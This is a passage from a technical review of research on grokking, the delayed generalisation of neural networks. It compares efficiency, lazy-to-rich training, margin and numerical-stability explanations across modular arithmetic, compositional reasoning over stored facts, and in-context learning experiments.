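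The argument may also explain why waiting time rises so steeply. A higher norm allows larger logits, and the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the correct answer's lead grows. Switching circuits would therefore barely reduce the loss of a memorising network with a high norm. A transformer multiplies more matrices in succession than the MLP, so its logits may also grow faster with the norm, which would fit its steeper exponent. AdamW complicates this explanation because it enlarges weak gradients, and Truong and colleagues do not derive either exponent from theory.

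The clamp experiment did not measure how much memorising and generalising each contributed to the logits. A network might generalise at a fixed norm for another reason, such as a tendency of gradient descent to find the rule even when doing so does not produce larger logits. A test of efficiency would need to separate the two circuits in the clamped networks and compare the logits each produces for a given norm. Varma and colleagues provide more direct evidence from networks trained on random labels, because they compared norms at similar logits instead of tracking the norm alone.

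## Delayed generalisation without weight decay

Networks sometimes generalise late even when nothing penalises large weights and the weight norm keeps growing. This is the strongest objection to the efficiency account, in which weight decay shifts norm from a memorising circuit to a generalising one that needs less of it. Power and colleagues' million-step run on division had no weight decay. In *When Data Falls Short*, networks that learned from a teacher generalised without weight decay while their norms rose. Both cases involve complications, such as an adaptive optimiser or a teacher, that might otherwise explain the result, but a simpler experiment avoids them.

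### A growing norm in a two-layer network

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on addition modulo 23. The training set contained 90% of the 529 possible sums. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the loss was the squared difference between each output and its target (1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others). Test loss fell long after training loss, and the weight norm increased during training. Other moduli, from 13 to 31, gave the same curves. They note that their results agree with earlier ones by Gromov (2023).

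Kumar and colleagues conclude that the efficiency account is wrong, because the generalising solution had a larger norm than the memorising one. Their experiment shows that late generalisation requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm, but it is weaker evidence about how much norm each circuit needs. Without weight decay, the network keeps weights it no longer uses, so its final norm is only an upper limit on the norm the rule requires. They also did not separate the two circuits or measure their norms.

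Because the training set is large, a network that only treats a + b and b + a alike could get about 86% of the unseen sums right. Some of the late improvement may therefore come from learning that the order does not matter.

### Lazy and rich training

Kumar and colleagues propose that networks generalise late because they start to learn new features late. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the output depends on them almost linearly:

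f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ∇f(W₀, x) · (W − W₀)

Here W₀ is the starting weights, x is the input, and ∇f(W₀, x) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. These responses are the network's features. Lazy training leaves them fixed and only adjusts how much the output relies on each one. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features. On this view, the memorising solution described by other researchers is a lazy fit to the training data, and generalisation begins when the features change.

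Kumar and colleagues control how lazy the training is with a number, α. They subtract the network's initial output from its current output and multiply the difference by α. With α = 100, a given change in output requires a weight change only about a hundredth as large as with α = 1, so the network can fit its training data before its features have changed much. With a small α, the weights have to move a long way to fit the data, so the features change from the beginning. They also divide the learning rate by α², which keeps the initial speed of learning the same for different values of α.

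On modular addition, a larger α lengthened the delay and a small enough α removed it. The same was true of a one-layer transformer like Nanda and colleagues', trained with AdamW and cross-entropy, where the delay almost disappeared at α = 0.15. Kumar and colleagues also removed the delay from an *Omnigrok* experiment on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) without changing the starting weights. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which would explain why they delayed generalisation in *Omnigrok*. In a two-layer network, the outcome depended mainly on α times the square of the scale of the starting weights.

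The mechanism is easiest to follow in a regression task that Kumar and colleagues analysed mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the target is half the square of a fixed weighted sum of them. The network's initial features mostly represent linear functions, which don't help predict a square. A lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to d² to learn the task, while a network that learns new features can learn it from far fewer. When the training set is between these sizes, the network first fits it with a mostly linear function, which makes test error worse. Its weights then slowly line up with the weighted sum used in the target, and test error falls. The network never generalised with 50 examples, generalised late with 120, and generalised without a delay with 500.

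The same neurons first support the poor fit and later the good one, so no second circuit is needed here. Kumar and colleagues still accept two of the three ingredients that Varma and colleagues proposed. They equate the memorising and generalising circuits with lazy and rich training, and agree that memorisation dominates early. They reject only the claim that the generalising circuit wins because it is more efficient.

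They also explain the effect of weight decay differently. Lazy training requires the weights to change in a coordinated way that leaves the features intact, and weight decay disrupts this by shrinking every weight regardless of its role. Their experiments fit this idea. A network with λ = 1 and α = 0.5 generalised after a long delay. Raising λ to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back.

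The lazy-to-rich account is weak for the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, which provides the strongest evidence for two circuits. That transformer stopped behaving like its lazy approximation early in training but still generalised late. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the move from lazy to rich training as sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, question whether there is a distinct lazy phase. They divide a network into two parts: the readout, which is its final matrix, and everything before it, which produces the representation. At points during training, they fit a new readout to the same training examples, with a penalty that discourages overfitting, and compare its accuracy with the network's. If the new readout does better, the representation already contains useful information that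 the network's own readout is not using.

From this and related measurements on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves gradually from early in training. The readout adapts faster and favours the training examples until the representation is good enough. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the generalising circuit forms long before test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues also conclude that the delay on handwritten digits comes from the unusual training recipe, which at first makes the representation worse. If so, we can infer little about modular addition from Kumar and colleagues' success in removing that delay.

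### Efficiency under cross-entropy

Varma and colleagues suspect that, without weight decay, gradient descent itself favours the generalising circuit. Researchers call this an implicit bias because no explicit penalty imposes it. For networks trained with cross-entropy, there is a mathematical reason to expect a bias towards efficiency.

The relevant quantity is the normalised margin. A training example's margin is its correct logit minus its highest wrong logit, and the normalised margin is the smallest margin in the training set divided by ||W||^κ. Here κ is again the exponent that describes how the outputs grow as all the weights are scaled up together. Networks that follow this scaling exactly are called homogeneous. A network with a higher normalised margin needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same logit gap, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

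Gradient descent with very small steps cannot lower a smoothed version of this quantity once the training loss is small. The proof is short for a task with two possible answers and the loss L = e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …, where m₁, m₂ and so on are the margins. Cross-entropy is almost identical to this loss when the margins are large. Let M = log(1/L), and suppose that L is below 1, so that M is positive. M is never above the smallest margin and is close to it when the margins are large.

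1. In a homogeneous network, a small proportional increase in all the weights raises each margin by κ times that proportion. The push of the gradient along the weights' current direction is therefore S/||W||, where S = κ(m₁e^(−m₁) + m₂e^(−m₂) + …). Every margin is at least M, so S is at least κLM.
2. The norm grows at the proportional rate S/||W||².
3. M grows at the proportional rate ||∇L||²/(LM). The full gradient is at least as long as its part along the weights, S/||W||, so this rate is at least S²/(||W||²LM), which in turn is at least κS/||W||².

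The smoothed margin M therefore grows at a relative rate at least κ times that of the norm, so M/||W||^κ cannot fall. If the norm rises by 1%, M rises by at least about κ%.

The norm can therefore rise while efficiency also rises. For example, in the earlier efficiency model with κ = 2, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, the squared norm is the generalising logit plus four times the memorising logit. If the wrong answers have logits of zero on the training examples, the margin is the sum of the two circuits' logits.

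| Memorising logit | Generalising logit | Margin | Norm | Margin per unit of squared norm | Norm needed for a margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.58 | 0.43 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 4.80 | 0.74 | 2.33 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The norm rises by a quarter from the first row to the last, while the normalised margin quadruples. The network has moved entirely to the more efficient circuit. Cross-entropy decreases as margins grow, which could also explain why the clamped networks generalised at a fixed norm.

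In linear models, the bias towards large margins acts very slowly. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) builds on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues (2018) about two classes that a flat boundary can separate. Without weight decay, the weights after t steps are log t times the vector that gives the largest margin, plus a bounded remainder. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the norm therefore roughly doubles, and the error in the weights' direction only halves.

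Vedantam and colleagues show how this can delay generalisation. Their model computes w · x + b, and the ideal boundary passes through the origin, so b should have no influence. The training examples nearest the boundary eventually dominate the gradient, and if most of them belong to one class, they push b away from zero. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/||w||. Since b settles at a finite value while ||w|| keeps growing, the boundary slowly moves back towards the origin. If b is 1 and ||w|| is log t after t steps, the distance is 0.14 after 1,000 steps and 0.07 after a million. Here the growing norm improves test accuracy in a model with fixed features and no competing circuits.

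The margin argument gives some support to Varma and colleagues' suggestion but falls well short of proving it for transformers. It shows only that the smoothed normalised margin does not fall. The margin may never reach its maximum, so a network could stay close to a memorising solution. Real transformers are also not exactly homogeneous, and Adam does not follow the gradient. A larger margin on the training examples does not guarantee correct answers on unseen ones, and test accuracy can fall again late in training, as in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*.

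The argument does not apply to squared error, so it cannot explain Kumar and colleagues' modular addition network. If the target for the correct answer is 1, squared error penalises an output of 2 as much as an output of 0, so the loss does not keep falling as the margin grows. Once every output matches its target, the gradient is zero, however inefficient the network is. In a linear model, gradient descent on squared error converges to the weights nearest the starting point that fit the data, and these have the smallest norm only if training starts from zero. Efficiency may still influence what a nonlinear network learns under squared error, but Kumar and colleagues' result needs an explanation that does not depend on margins. Late feature learning is the best candidate.

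### Rounding errors in the loss

In theory, cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the wrong ones grows, but on a computer the loss can reach exactly 0. To calculate the probability of the correct answer, the computer divides by 1 + e^(−lead) + …, with one exponential for each wrong answer. In the common 32-bit number format, adding less than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. The total therefore rounds to 1 at a lead of about 17 if there is one wrong answer, or 17 to 21 if there are 112 equally likely ones, depending on the order of addition. The computed probability is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, so training on that example stops raising its correct logit.

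*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto and colleagues, 2025) calls this softmax collapse, after the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities. According to *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026), that paper identifies these rounding errors as the reason networks fail to generalise without regularisation. A network that has memorised its training data keeps enlarging its logits, and without weight decay it can reach the limit of the number format before the rule has become strong enough. Weight decay avoids the problem by keeping the logits small.

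Prieto and colleagues' alternative, StableMax, changes the softmax function. Softmax replaces each logit x with eˣ before dividing by the total. StableMax uses x + 1 if x is zero or more, which grows far more slowly than eˣ, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative. Suppose the correct logit is 20 and the 112 wrong ones are zero. Ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of about 0.0000002, whereas StableMax gives the correct answer a probability of only 16% and a loss of 1.85. Doubling the correct logit lowers the StableMax loss to 1.32. Because the loss can still fall, training can continue for long enough for the model to find the rule without weight decay.

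A network that fails to generalise without weight decay may have failed only because softmax collapse made its gradient too small for the computer to represent, not because it needed weight decay to favour the rule. But stable arithmetic is not always enough. In *When Data Falls Short*, networks trained with StableMax and weight decay generalised in about 6,000 steps instead of the usual 10,000 or so. Without weight decay or a teacher, networks trained with StableMax still did not generalise in the time allowed, although they might have in a run as long as Power and colleagues'.

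Besides removing rounding errors, StableMax makes the loss shrink much more slowly than cross-entropy does as the logits grow, so the proof about margins does not directly apply to StableMax. If a network generalises with StableMax and without weight decay, then weight decay is unnecessary, but ordinary cross-entropy might still lead to a different solution in exact arithmetic.

Adaptive optimisers may be another cause of late changes. Thilak and colleagues (2022) described slingshots, in which training alternates between stable and unstable phases, and argued that these produce delayed generalisation. Slingshots could matter for networks trained with Adam and no weight decay, because an unstable phase can move the weights a long way after the loss has become tiny. They cannot explain every case, because Kumar and colleagues found the delay with plain gradient descent.

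### Penalties other than weight decay

If weight decay matters only because it penalises the Euclidean norm of the weights, replacing it with a different penalty should remove its effect. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tried two alternatives on an MLP that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the sums. The first penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours sparse solutions, with many weights at zero. The second penalised the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours low-rank matrices, with few independent directions.

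Both penalties produced delayed generalisation. As with weight decay, the delay was longer when the product of the learning rate and the penalty's strength was smaller. With the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even though the network generalised. Nanda and colleagues had tried such a penalty on their transformer without success. Differences in the network and the penalty's strength may explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has isolated the reason.

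In a model with two weights, a penalty other than weight decay can lead to the right rule while the norm of the weights rises. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the rule is "copy the first number", and the only training example is (2, 1) with the answer 2. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches (0.8, 0.4), the fitting weights with the smallest norm. The weights for the rule are (1, 0), which have a larger norm (1 instead of 0.89) but a smaller sum of absolute values (1 instead of 1.2). Weight decay would therefore keep the model at the wrong solution, while a weak penalty on the sum of absolute values would move it close to the right one as its norm grows.

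Notsawo and colleagues prove a general version of this behaviour. If a weak penalty of strength β is added to the training loss, and the loss satisfies a technical condition at the starting point, training has two stages. The network first fits its data while staying near its starting weights. It then takes a further number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ) to bring the penalty close to its lowest value among the solutions that fit. Generalisation is delayed if the low-penalty solutions also generalise. The theorem does not assume two circuits, and it does not show whether a given penalty favours the rule in a given task.

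Notsawo and colleagues found that adding layers to a linear network let it recover sparse or low-rank solutions without regularisation, because gradient descent in deeper networks is biased towards them. Shallow networks needed an explicit penalty. Weight decay could not replace it when the solution was sparse, as test error changed abruptly but the network did not generalise.

These results suggest a broader form of the efficiency account, in which the solution that training penalises least, whether explicitly or through implicit bias, should eventually replace the others. The weight norm is then one possible measure of that penalty, and the right one mainly when weight decay or cross-entropy makes it so. The broader claim is harder to test, because a researcher has to identify what training penalises before running it. Otherwise, one can always find some measure by which the winning solution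 was penalised less.

### What the proofs assume

Most proofs of delayed generalisation include weight decay, but they give it different roles. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2024), Lyu and colleagues studied homogeneous networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. They proved that the network first behaves like a lazy model, then changes sharply to a different bias after a time inversely proportional to the weight decay strength λ. Their theory describes one network under two successive biases, so it does not need separate circuits. Xu and colleagues object that the theory does not fully prove delayed generalisation, because it guarantees only that training approaches a point that meets certain necessary conditions for the best solution, and such a point may not generalise.

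Xu and colleagues give a complete proof for a much simpler case, ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model has fixed features and more weights than training examples. One part of its weight vector affects the predictions on the training examples, and gradient descent corrects it quickly. The other part doesn't affect those predictions, so fitting the training data leaves it at its random starting values. These values make predictions on new inputs worse, and only weight decay shrinks them, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step.

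With 100 examples, 1,000 random features, a learning rate of 1 and λ = 0.0001, their formulas guarantee that test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. Training error should fall below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, assuming the standard large-sample estimate for a data-dependent quantity. Reducing λ can make the delay arbitrarily long. The model has no competing circuits, and its features never change. Without weight decay, the harmful part of the weights would never disappear, so this mechanism cannot explain Kumar and colleagues' network either.

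Pracher and colleagues connect weight decay to feature learning instead. Their spectral theory covers homogeneous networks trained with squared error. Weight decay pulls the outputs slightly below their targets, so some error remains after every training answer is right. When the features are nearly fixed, the share of the target that remains as error in a given direction is

κλ / (Λ + κλ)

where Λ measures how strongly the current features support that direction, and λ is scaled to match the loss. With κ = 2 and λ = 0.01, the share is 2% in a direction where Λ = 1, but 67% where Λ = 0.01. The largest relative errors are thus in the directions that the network represents worst. These errors keep changing the features, and in modular addition they can strengthen the waves that the rule needs until unseen answers become correct.

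In this theory, weight decay helps by leaving some error for the network to learn from, not by favouring the more efficient of two circuits. There is a single set of features, which becomes steadily better suited to the task. If λ is zero, no error remains once the network fits its training data completely, so any feature learning would have to happen before then. This is possible in Kumar and colleagues' experiments because training loss can stay low for a long time without reaching zero.

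The theory also depends on several simplifications. It follows one wave at a time, ignoring interactions between waves, and assumes, without deriving it, that the remaining error strengthens the useful directions. Pracher and colleagues tested the theory on a grid of 7,560 MLPs with different learning rates and weight decays, and on 1,890 transformers, all trained on addition modulo 23. In both cases, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The boundaries between memorising and generalising networks had the predicted shapes, but the researchers fitted the curves to those boundaries.

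That timing does not favour any one explanation, because the ridge regression model predicts the same proportionality with features that never change, and Notsawo and colleagues' theorem predicts it for many penalties. Measurements inside the network are more informative. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues saw wave patterns in the features sharpen between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. A model with fixed features cannot explain this sharpening, but a slowly growing generalising circuit can, so the observation is equally compatible with the spectral theory and with competition between two circuits.

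## Tests on combining facts, in-context learning and language-model pretraining

In modular addition, one rule covers every example, and either the memorising or the generalising circuit can fit the whole training set alone. Researchers have also looked for the same competition in tasks that lack one or both of these features, where a network has to combine stored facts, learn from its input or predict ordinary text.

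### Combining two stored facts

A network that has stored "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing down the step in between. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented facts in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. Their standard data set has 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 of 200 possible relations, giving 40,000 single facts. A combined fact joins two single facts through the entity they share, called the bridge (Michelle in the example).

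The training set contained all the individual facts and a random selection of the combined ones. Wang and colleagues chose 2,000 individual facts to leave out of the combined training examples, which gave them two tests. The easier test used new combinations of facts that the network had already seen in other combinations. The harder test combined facts that the network had seen only on their own.

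The network was an eight-layer transformer with about 57 million weights. In the main run, the training set had 7.2 combined facts for each individual fact available for combining. Training accuracy passed 99% at about step 14,000, when accuracy on the easier test had not yet exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy on the easier test approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on the harder test stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

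With λ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay halves an unsupported weight in about 69,000 steps. The delay lasted about ten times as long, so weight decay had time to remove a memorising circuit if the network contained one.

### The circuit behind the combined answers

Wang and colleagues used two methods to examine the network's internal states. The logit lens multiplies an internal state by the network's output matrix to show the token that state most resembles. Causal tracing replaces one internal state with the corresponding state from a slightly different question and counts how often the answer changes.

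In the network that had generalised, they found a circuit with two stages.

1. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and put the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. They also carry the second relation to layer 5 at its own position.
2. The layers after layer 5 use the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the second fact, and output the answer.

The first stage was partly in place when the delay began. The bridge entity was readable at layer 5 with the logit lens throughout, but at first replacing that state hardly ever changed the answer. The state's influence on the answer grew greatly over the delay, and the second relation also became easier to read at layer 5. Wang and colleagues infer that the second stage formed then, and that before that, the network answered most training questions by linking the whole question directly to its answer.

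As in modular addition, a generalising circuit grew gradually while training accuracy stayed perfect. The evidence for the memorising circuit is less direct, because Wang and colleagues inferred it from the bridge entity's weak influence and did not trace how the network recalled the combined facts.

### Counting the stored facts

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to efficiency, and they approximate each circuit's complexity by the number of facts it must store. A memorising circuit stores all the single facts and all the combined facts in the training set. A generalising circuit stores the single facts in the lower layers, and its upper layers store a second copy of every fact that serves as a second step. The counts below are for 2,000 entities.

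| Combined facts per single fact | Facts the memorising circuit stores | Facts the generalising circuit stores, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 245,000 | 78,000 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 382,000 | 78,000 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |

Networks generalised faster when the training set had more combined facts per single fact. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on the easier test reached 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off, so the delay had almost disappeared. Stronger weight decay also made generalisation faster.

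Both results fit the efficiency account, but other explanations predict them too. Under almost any theory, a rule is easier to learn from more examples, and weight decay also sets the length of the delay in the ridge regression model, which has no circuits. Wang and colleagues did not measure the weight norm of either circuit.

The count also gives no critical ratio at which the two circuits would be equally efficient. Each combined fact in the training set requires at most one extra copy in the upper layers, so the generalising circuit never stores more facts than the memorising one. The count leaves out the weights that connect the two lookups, and only these could make memorising more efficient. One could look for a critical ratio by taking a network that has generalised and training it further on very few combined facts, as Varma and colleagues did with sums.

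### Data size or data distribution

When Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities but kept nine combined facts per single fact, test accuracy lagged training accuracy by about the same number of epochs. They conclude that the distribution of the training data matters, not its size, and suggest correcting earlier explanations based on a critical data size.

The conflict with Varma and colleagues is smaller than this suggests. Adding entities changes the task, because the generalising circuit must store more facts. If the circuit's squared norm grows in proportion to the number of entities, the critical dataset size in the simple model does too, so the larger training set is no further above the critical size than before. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument when they say that adding data at a fixed ratio leaves the relative efficiency of the circuits unchanged. Their result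 rules out a single critical size for all versions of the task, but the efficiency theory does not claim that there is one.

The ratio also expresses what share of all possible examples is in the training set. Each usable fact leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts, so the ratio can be at most about 19, and a ratio of 9 corresponds to about 47% of all combinations. Researchers studying modular addition also usually report the share of sums they train on.

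### Facts never seen in combination

The traced circuit explains why the network fails the harder test. The upper layers store only the facts that appeared as second steps in training. Storing the other 2,000 facts there would increase the weight norm without improving any training answer, so weight decay discourages it. The more efficient circuit generalises only as far as the training examples require, which may not cover every case the rule applies to.

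If this explanation is right, a network that can use the same stored copy for both steps should do better. When Wang and colleagues gave the first four and last four layers the same weights, the network began to answer the harder questions, though much later than the easier ones.

They also tried a task for which an ordinary transformer needs only one copy of the facts. The network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to identify which of two entities had the higher value. It can look up both values in the same layers because neither lookup depends on the other's result. The network again generalised late, but this time it also succeeded on entities whose attributes had not appeared in any training comparison.

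In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out some entities' attribute values and instead gave comparisons between these entities and others. The training set contained 563,000 facts, all of which follow from 20,000 attribute values. The network correctly answered 99.3% of new comparisons between entities whose values it had never seen, while guessing would get a third right. When asked for the missing values directly, it got most of them right. The network can fit the training set much more compactly by storing inferred values than by storing each comparison, so we would expect this result if training favours efficient circuits.

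### A new circuit or more facts for an old one

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied how frequencies compete in modular addition, question whether late generalisation involves a new circuit in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. They trained transformers with shared weights on the same kind of data, with 18 combined facts for each single fact, and tracked performance on the harder test.

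| Steps | What the network does on the harder test |
|---|---|
| About 100,000 | Has fitted the training data, but does not yet reliably find the bridge entity |
| By about 300,000 | Finds the bridge entity in its middle layers |
| After 1 million | Uses the bridge entity reliably to answer |

They then trained another network with extra examples that paired each held-out fact used in the test with an ordinary fact. The held-out fact appeared in the same step of the combination as in the test. No training example combined two held-out facts, so the test questions were still new. Within 300,000 steps, this network found the bridge entity in every question it answered correctly, as the slower network eventually did. The two networks also performed equally well when He and colleagues later taught them new facts.

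They conclude that the network forms its reasoning path early, for facts it has often seen combined, and that the long delay is the time it takes to connect rarely combined facts to this path. On this view, the late rise in test accuracy doesn't require a new circuit to replace an old one.

This explains He and colleagues' own networks well, but it does not refute Wang and colleagues' explanation, because the two studies measured different delays. Wang and colleagues found theirs on the easier test, in networks without shared weights and mostly at lower ratios. At the ratio of 18 that He and colleagues used, even Wang and colleagues' network had almost no delay on that test. A network that learns to combine ordinary facts this quickly may never store many of the combined answers, which would leave little for a generalising circuit to displace.

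The claim that the paths are identical also rests on the logit lens alone. Wang and colleagues used the same method and found the bridge entity when it barely influenced the answer. Finding it in two networks therefore does not establish that both use it in the same way. Causal tracing would be a stronger test.

In another experiment, He and colleagues added extra examples only for facts in the second step. Accuracy on the harder test still rose late, but correct answers no longer coincided with a correctly identified bridge entity, so the network must have reached them in some other way. Late generalisation alone therefore does not establish that the expected circuit has formed.

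To test how far the circuit transfers, He and colleagues continued training the networks on 2,000 new single facts, along with 8,000 old facts and their combinations. Networks that had the circuit could use a new fact as the first step almost immediately. When the new fact was the second step, they usually found the right bridge entity but failed to give the right answer. Networks that had generalised without the circuit memorised the new facts but could not combine them.

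The failure on the second step is surprising in a network with shared weights, because one stored copy of a fact should serve both steps. Apparently, a network that can recall a fact when the question names the entity can't always recall it when its own middle layers produce the entity. The number of facts a circuit stores is therefore only a rough guide to how many weights it needs.

### In-context learning and induction heads

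In-context learning means using information in the input to do something new without changing the weights. In-weights learning is ordinary learning, which stores information in the weights during training. Suppose the input pairs a picture of a handwritten character with the label 7 and then shows another picture of the same character. A network can answer 7 by using the pair in the input or by using the label it learned in training.

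The best-known mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, which works with a second attention head in an earlier layer. When a sequence has the form A B … A, the two heads complete it with B.

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the list of numbers at B now also records that A came before.
2. At the second A, the induction head searches for a token that came after an A, finds B and copies it to the output.

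This works for any A and B, including pairs the network has never seen, so it is a generalising circuit. A network that had memorised which label follows which picture would fail if the labels changed.

### A general strategy that fades

In 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can appear during training and then disappear if training continues long enough. This is the opposite of what happens in modular addition, where the strategy that works on new examples appears last and stays.

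Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. Each input contained two labelled pictures of handwritten characters and a third picture to label. One of the first two pictures always showed the same character as the third, so the network could get the label from the context. It could also rely on memory, because each of the 12,800 characters, with 20 pictures each, kept the same label throughout training.

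Singh and colleagues distinguished the strategies by swapping the two labels in the context. A network that relies on the context gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Early in training, the network used the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it had both strategies but relied increasingly on memory, until memory determined the answer.

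In its final strategy, the network recalled from its weights which label belonged to a picture, but it needed that label to be somewhere in the context. If the right label was missing, accuracy was barely above chance. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, referred to below as the recall strategy.

### Strategies that share parts

Both strategies used the same second layer, whose heads found the right label in the context and copied it to the output. They differed in the first layer, where heads attended to the previous token for in-context learning and to their own token for recall.

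Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping layers between copies of the same network saved at different points in training. Putting the fully trained second layer into earlier copies did not change their behaviour, except at the very start of training. The network's behaviour stopped changing when they held the embedding and first layer at an earlier stage. The switch from one strategy to the other therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

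Because the two strategies share a layer, one can also help the other develop. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data where the labels changed from one input to the next, so only in-context learning could succeed. Learning stalled for a long time. It was fast when they copied the second layer from a fully trained network and kept it fixed, even though that network had used recall.

The finished network had passed through a phase of in-context learning, which might have left traces in its second layer. In a stricter test, Singh and colleagues took the second layer from a network trained only on data that required recall. Layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not. Once recall was fully formed, in-context learning did not emerge even when the data allowed both. Singh and colleagues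 call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

They summarise the process in a small model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, trained on the loss

(L₁ + μ) L₂ + α ||a||² ||d||²

L₁ is the error of in-context learning, which uses a, b and c. L₂ is the error of recall, which uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer. The last term penalises having both a and d, because the first layer's heads cannot easily serve both strategies. In the simulation, d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, which makes recall slower to learn.

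If μ is zero, learning either strategy perfectly brings the first term to zero, so the one learned faster wins and stays. If μ is positive, only recall can bring the term to zero. *L₁* then falls quickly, but rises again as *d* grows and forces *a* back to zero. As in Varma and colleagues' simulation with two lookup tables, the researchers set the preference for one strategy by hand.

### Efficiency and a better fit

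The disappearance of in-context learning looks like a counterexample to the efficiency account. In-context learning stores no labels, yet it gives way to a strategy that has to store labels for 12,800 characters. If the weight norm decided the outcome, one might expect in-context learning to win.

However, the efficiency account compares circuits that produce the same logits on the training examples, and these two strategies may not fit the training data equally well. In-context learning has to match two different pictures of the same character, which is harder than matching a picture to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching picture in the context identical to the one the network had to label, and in-context learning then persisted. In a 12-layer transformer, it declined slowly when the pictures differed but showed no sign of fading when they were identical.

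This suggests that the network abandoned in-context learning because recall gave a lower training loss. Cross-entropy alone can produce that outcome, and Singh and colleagues list no weight decay among their training settings. Their result therefore limits the scope of the efficiency account more than it contradicts it. A strategy that fits the training data better can win over a more efficient one, especially if weight decay is weak or absent.

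The shared layer is a more serious complication. Suppose the shared weights have a squared norm of 6, in-context learning needs another 1 and recall needs another 3. The totals are then 7 and 9, so the two strategies look similarly efficient. But a network that already has the shared weights needs only 1 more for in-context learning or 3 more for recall, a threefold difference. The relevant comparison depends on what the network has already learned, which a single norm for each circuit doesn't capture.

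Sharing also changes how the slow and fast circuits interact. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the slow circuit has its own strength and does not help the fast one grow. In Singh and colleagues' network, however, the fast strategy emerged quickly only because the slower one was developing alongside it.

### Four algorithms for one task

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found a similar reversal on a task that can be described more precisely. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. Every training step used new sequences, so the network could not learn by storing them, but the tables came from a fixed set that it could memorise.

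A network can predict the next state by retrieval, which finds the stored tables that best match the sequence so far and predicts from them, or by inference, which estimates the probabilities from the sequence alone. Each method can use the frequency of either single states or transitions between them, which gives four algorithms. Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four reproduced the network's predictions almost perfectly.

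Inference works on any chain, but it needs more context than retrieval. Suppose a sequence has left state A three times, twice for B and once for C. The inference formula adds 1 to every count, so it gives B a probability of (1 + 2)/(10 + 3), or 23%, whatever the true value is. Retrieval can use the rest of the sequence to identify the chain and then take the exact probability from that chain's table. Retrieval is therefore the better method on the training chains, but its tables do not apply to new chains.

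Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, and those trained on many used inference. A network trained on 64 chains began to use inference from transitions, but after about 1,000 steps it slowly returned to retrieval. Its predictions for new chains got worse as those for the training chains improved. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training tables from the network's neurons after it had returned to retrieval, but not while it used inference. This supports the idea that retrieval relies on stored tables.

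As with the handwritten characters, the memorising strategy won because it fitted the training data better. The amount of storage needed also seems to matter. A table for ten states contains 90 independent probabilities, while one for two states contains only 2.

| Network | Chains | Probabilities to store | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ten states | 64 | 5,760 | Inference from transitions appears, then fades |
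| Four times as wide, ten states | 1,024 | 92,160 | Smallest number of chains at which inference from transitions appears |
| Standard width, two states | 2,048 | 4,096 | Inference from transitions does not win |

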